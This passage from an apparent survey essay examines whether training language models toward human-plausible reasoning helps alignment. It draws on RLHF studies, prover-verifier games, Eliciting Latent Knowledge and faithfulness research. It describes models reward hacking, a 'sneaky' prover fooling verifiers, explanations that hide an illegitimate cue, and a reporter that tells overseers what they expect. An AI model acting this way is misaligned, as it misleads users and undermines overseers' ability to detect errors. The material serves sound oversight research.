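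Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They also said that many developers cut off long texts during training. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary RLHF does so. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, but the size of the effect probably depends heavily on whether the source of the reward has access to the evidence. In another test by Wen and colleagues, models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less when their answers were wrong.

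### Steps that a reader can check

Mathematics offers more favourable evidence for training on people's judgements of a model's reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. They used the labels to train a grader that estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but lowering one step to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.16, so a good ending can't make up for a mistake in the middle.

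The model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem in a test set, and the step-by-step grader picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. A grader trained only on whether final answers were correct did so for 72.4%, and choosing the most common answer gave 69.6%. The step-by-step grader's lead grew as the number of solutions increased, even though a larger pool is more likely to include wrong solutions that the grader rates highly and therefore picks.

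But Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. In a 2025 report on training their R1 model, DeepSeek's researchers said that graders of this kind led to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. They also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was correct. They relied mainly on automatic checks of the final answer instead. Step-by-step grading can therefore be good for selecting solutions but unsafe as a training reward.

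In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a large model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles, with a smaller model, the verifier, grading its solutions. The large model earned rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that fooled it. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

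The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although they had played no part in the training. They got worse at judging the sneaky ones, which confirms that training can make wrong reasoning more convincing to people when it rewards that. Training only for correct answers produced the most accurate model, but its solutions were harder for people to judge. The method needs problems with known answers, because researchers otherwise couldn't tell which solutions to reward in each role.

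These methods work better than general approval because people can catch an error in a checkable step however well it is worded. Anyone can recalculate 47 × 6 and find that it is not 292. In the approval formula, a good check keeps *b* low, so a model can increase its reward only by being correct more often. A judge who has no time to read a long passage cannot check an argument about it in this way. A check also has to cover enough of the work. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run every program, but a few simple tests did not expose the errors.

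Readability alone does not provide this protection. Davies and Bearman propose that developers rate chains of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), ignoring whether the reasoning is correct or faithful, and measure those properties separately. This matters because Wen and colleagues found that consistent, easily followed arguments were among the features that helped wrong answers pass.

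If every step in a solution is valid, the answer is correct even if the model found it in some other way and wrote the steps afterwards. People who only want a correct answer can therefore accept unfaithful reasoning if they can check all of it, but people who want to know why a model chose an action cannot. Suppose a model is asked to recommend one of two drugs, and its instructions mention that the maker of the first is a sponsor. The model recommends the first drug and lists three real benefits. A grader who checks those benefits will find no mistake, even if the model would have recommended the other drug without the sponsorship. To find that out, someone would have to remove the mention of the sponsorship and ask again.

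## Is human-plausible reasoning a sound target for alignment?

The model that recommended the sponsor's drug gave reasons a doctor might accept, although the sponsorship may have decided its choice. Human-plausible reasoning can come from a model that reasons much as people do, or from one that has only learned what people accept. The argument for training models towards it has three premises:

- People can oversee only what they can follow.
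- Models that use human concepts fail in ways people can predict.
- Human priors (assumptions about which evidence should count) rule out shortcuts that nobody has listed.

The conclusion is that developers should train models to reason in ways people find plausible.

Research on explanations offers some support for the premise about oversight. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found that users could not make sense of even correct technical explanations, and argues that they may gain more from explanations that fit their context and familiar patterns of reasoning. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reports that most authors count plausibility as part of interpretability because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a student asks a language model for the value of 5! and the model may have memorised the answer,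 120. The student would learn nothing from being told that, but would learn from seeing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. In medicine, Agarwal and colleagues would put an accurate account of the model's reasoning ahead of a plausible one, because a doctor needs to know if an epilepsy prediction really depends on the day of the appointment.

Fel and colleagues make the argument about predictable failures. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) provide an example in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They found that a standard image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. Someone who thinks of a lizard as an animal would not expect the mistakes this could cause.

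Ilyas and colleagues conclude that models need human priors to be both robust and interpretable, which is close to the premise about shortcuts. For example, a radiologist who marks the lungs in an image excludes dates, arrows and everything else outside them, without needing to know which of these is a shortcut.

The last two premises concern what a model uses to reach its answer, but a reward for plausibility usually depends on what the model displays. The premise about oversight has a different weakness, which is that it only supports reasoning people can follow. People can follow reasoning they would not have produced, as when a mathematician checks a proof she would never have found.

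### The incentive to persuade

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an aim of whoever gives an explanation, rather than a property of the explanation. People explain things to improve their own understanding, to let others check it, to teach, to assign blame, or to justify a decision and persuade. Someone who asks a model for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. Training a model for plausibility therefore serves a different aim from the user's. This matters most when the model is wrong, because a persuasive explanation would help to hide a mistake that a faithful one would help to expose. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. They would rather have the model show its steps and let the user decide whether those steps are plausible.

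The argument requires only that an explanation can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that training rewards this. The model need not intend anything. Suppose 10% of a model's decisions depend on a cue that people consider illegitimate. People approve 95% of its explanations for the other decisions but only 20% of those that mention the cue, so overall approval is 87.5%. The model can raise approval to 95% either by dropping the cue or by still using it and giving a more acceptable reason. Both earn the same reward for plausibility, but if the cue also helps the model get answers right, the rest of the training favours using it and hiding it.

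Wen and colleagues found that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained on human approval, which fits this argument. The argument applies less where people can check every step, as in the mathematics problems that Kirchner and colleagues used.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about that state. The reporter might translate the internal state and answer that the diamond is gone, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would believe and answer that the diamond is safe.

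Both reporters can do well in training, because people supply the answers used to grade them. If people judge 990 of 1,000 training cases correctly and the thief fools them in the other 10, the translating reporter matches 990 of their answers, and the reporter that predicts human beliefs matches all 1,000. If the developers find and remove the 10 bad cases, the two reporters tie. A reward for plausibility has the same weakness, since it measures how well an explanation fits what people already believe.

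### Do people accept wrong answers because of convincing explanations?

Misleading explanations do less harm if people can recognize them as misleading. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, tested how explanations affect decisions in three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

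Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that most supported its answer reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. They tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law questions they made people's decisions worse when it was wrong. For the reviews, the researchers also tested highlights chosen by a person. These should have been more plausible than automatic ones, but they did not significantly improve accuracy either.

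Many of these participants could have done the task without help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who mostly could not check the answers themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. The table gives the results for five groups of 25 people.

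| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The figures support this only in part. Written reasoning led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw arguments for and against. Each acceptance figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. Both the rise in wrong answers accepted with one-sided arguments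 and the fall with arguments for and against are smaller than that.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the written reasoning, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards, while DeepSeek R1 had produced the written reasoning before answering. Feeling that they understood the model's reasoning was also a poor sign that participants had judged its answer well. When they found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not.

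*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 people read one AI-written moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had removed an important step from some explanations and added contradictions or invented details to others.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
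|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People noticed contradictions and inventions fairly often and trusted the model less when an explanation contained them. They usually missed omissions, which were also the most common error in explanations that models produced without any tampering. This suggests that people may struggle to detect unfaithful reasoning, which often misleads by leaving something out. These readers could check the explanations against the scenario, but an influence such as the sponsorship may be hidden from readers. Confident wording reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% and had no clear effect on trust.

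Trust was strongly correlated (0.82) with agreement with the model's verdict. That may be less worrying than it sounds, because people have little else to go by when a moral question has no answer they can look up. Park and colleagues chose such questions as a worst case.

Other studies suggest who is most affected by AI explanations and why. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations seemed to be the most convincing kind for people without AI experience, whether or not the AI was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who felt they could rely on an AI used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence felt less able to rely on it. The link between reliance and use of explanations was weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*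 (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content.

These studies provide stronger evidence that explanations make people accept more answers overall than that they make people accept more wrong answers in particular. But none of the studies trained a model to convince participants. Wen and colleagues came closer to doing so, and approval of wrong answers rose by 18 to 24 points.

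### Matching how people judge similarity

Developers can also train a model on human judgement without rewarding it for an explanation. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with a task where people pick the odd one out of three pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture.

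An existing collection contained 4.7 million human choices, but they covered only 1,854 pictures. Models trained directly on these choices overfitted and usually became worse at classifying ImageNet pictures. The researchers therefore kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained a small adjustment to its output to match people's choices. They used this "teacher" to judge 10 million new sets of three pictures, then trained other models on its judgements.

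The training compares probabilities rather than single choices. A model represents picture *i* as a list of numbers *z*ᵢ, and the similarity of two pictures is *s*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ. For each set of three pictures, the probability that *i* and *j* are the most similar pair is exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the model's, after scaling the model's similarities, so the model also learns how clear-cut each choice is.

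On sets of three pictures from very different categories, the models agreed with the majority of people 35–57% of the time before this training and 66–69% afterwards. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The models also became less certain about the choices that took people longer, which gives some support to the premise that human-like models are easier to predict. The training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests where the models learned new categories from one labelled picture each. Every model tested also did better, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs chosen because they tend to fool classifiers.

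Only part of this improvement came from human choices. As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues used the same teacher without adjusting it for human choices. A standard classifier's agreement with people on the broad comparisons rose from 36% to 56% with the unadjusted teacher and to 68% with the adjusted one. Human choices mattered less for learning from one picture, where most of the improvement came from the teacher and the training method. Adding human choices improved accuracy in 80 of 110 comparisons, usually by a small amount.

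This method produces no explanations, so it gives a model no reason to make them persuasive. It also doesn't show why a model gives a particular answer. For example, a model might group lizards with other animals and still recognise a particular species by the background. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves doubt that perfect agreement with human judgement is always desirable, since that judgement has flaws and may vary between cultures.

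### Teaching people what the model has learned

Training a model to reason in ways people find plausible may discard knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such knowledge to people instead. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person.

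They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and looked for directions that distinguished the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred. To keep each concept simple, they minimised the sum of the absolute values of the direction's components. They then kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn, and turned these into chess puzzles. In one position, most people playing White would capture on the right-hand side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the left.

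Four leading grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves. Moves that an expert might have rejected as implausible seemed reasonable after the expert had seen enough examples.

The study had only four participants, so it is better evidence that such teaching is possible than that it works reliably. The score measured whether the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may reflect practice or imitation. The filter removed concepts that another AI system could not learn, so the result shows little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Few areas have both a clear test of success and experts as skilled as these. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because truth is much easier to establish in chess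 than at the frontier of medicine or science.

### Training for faithfulness

Training a model to reveal what influenced it addresses the problem of persuasion more directly. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues first trained a model on examples of reasoning that acknowledged when a cue in the question had influenced the answer. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with different cues, giving a high reward for the wrong answers those cues pointed to. Afterwards, 6% of the model's responses exploited a cue without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model that skipped the first stage.

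The first stage made exploitation easier to detect but did not stop it. It also used cues the researchers had planted, so they knew what an honest explanation should mention. For an ordinary question, nobody has a list of what actually influenced the answer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that there is no agreed measure of faithfulness. A model rewarded for passing one test may learn to pass it without becoming more faithful. For example, if it is rewarded for mentioning planted hints, it could learn to mention every hint, including those it did not use.

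### Reward, test or constraint

Developers can use plausibility as a training reward, which changes the model; as a test, which scores a finished model; or as a design constraint, which limits what evidence the model can use or what form its reasoning can take. The main objections apply differently to each use.

| Objection | Training reward | Test result | Design constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It encourages persuasion | Yes | Only if developers select models by the score | Only if the model can satisfy the constraint without changing what it relies on |
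| It may reveal nothing about the model | Yes | Yes | Not if the constraint controls the evidence the model receives |
| It may exclude good evidence | Yes | Yes, if developers reject models with low scores | Yes |

Rewarding models for plausible reasoning is safest when people can check the reasoning thoroughly and care only whether the answer is right. It is most dangerous when developers also use the reasoning to detect misconduct, as the accidental penalty during the development of Gemini 4 Argon showed.

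A test gives the model no incentive unless the result affects training or selection. The objection to a test is that a high score may have nothing to do with the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that such scores compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. A program that traces the edges in a picture can produce a convincing map without using the model.

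A low plausibility score may also be misleading if people could explain the answer in several ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore recommends against treating one human explanation as the standard for ambiguous or subjective tasks. Plausibility is more useful as a test once researchers have separate evidence that an explanation is faithful. If a faithful map highlights a hospital's label on an X-ray, a radiologist can recognize that as implausible and check whether the model is using the label as a shortcut.

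Design constraints come closest to what the original argument needs, because they can limit what a model uses as well as what it displays. However, they tend to reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compared three kinds of classifier that receive only selected words with similar classifiers that receive the full text. The restricted classifiers made more errors in 23 of 25 comparisons, and in one case nearly three times as many. The constraint can also fail if the component that selects the words has already processed the whole review and determined the classification, as in the example about the film on Iran.

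Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the classifier first decides from the full text and a second component then finds words that lead the classifier to the same decision on their own. This avoids the loss of accuracy and stops the selection from influencing the decision, but it no longer guarantees that the classifier based its decision on the selected words. A classifier that called the film review negative because of "Iran" might also call it negative when it reads only "disappointed", so "disappointed" would pass the check. The word would be real evidence for the verdict, as Jacovi and Goldberg intend, but a reader could mistake it for the cause.
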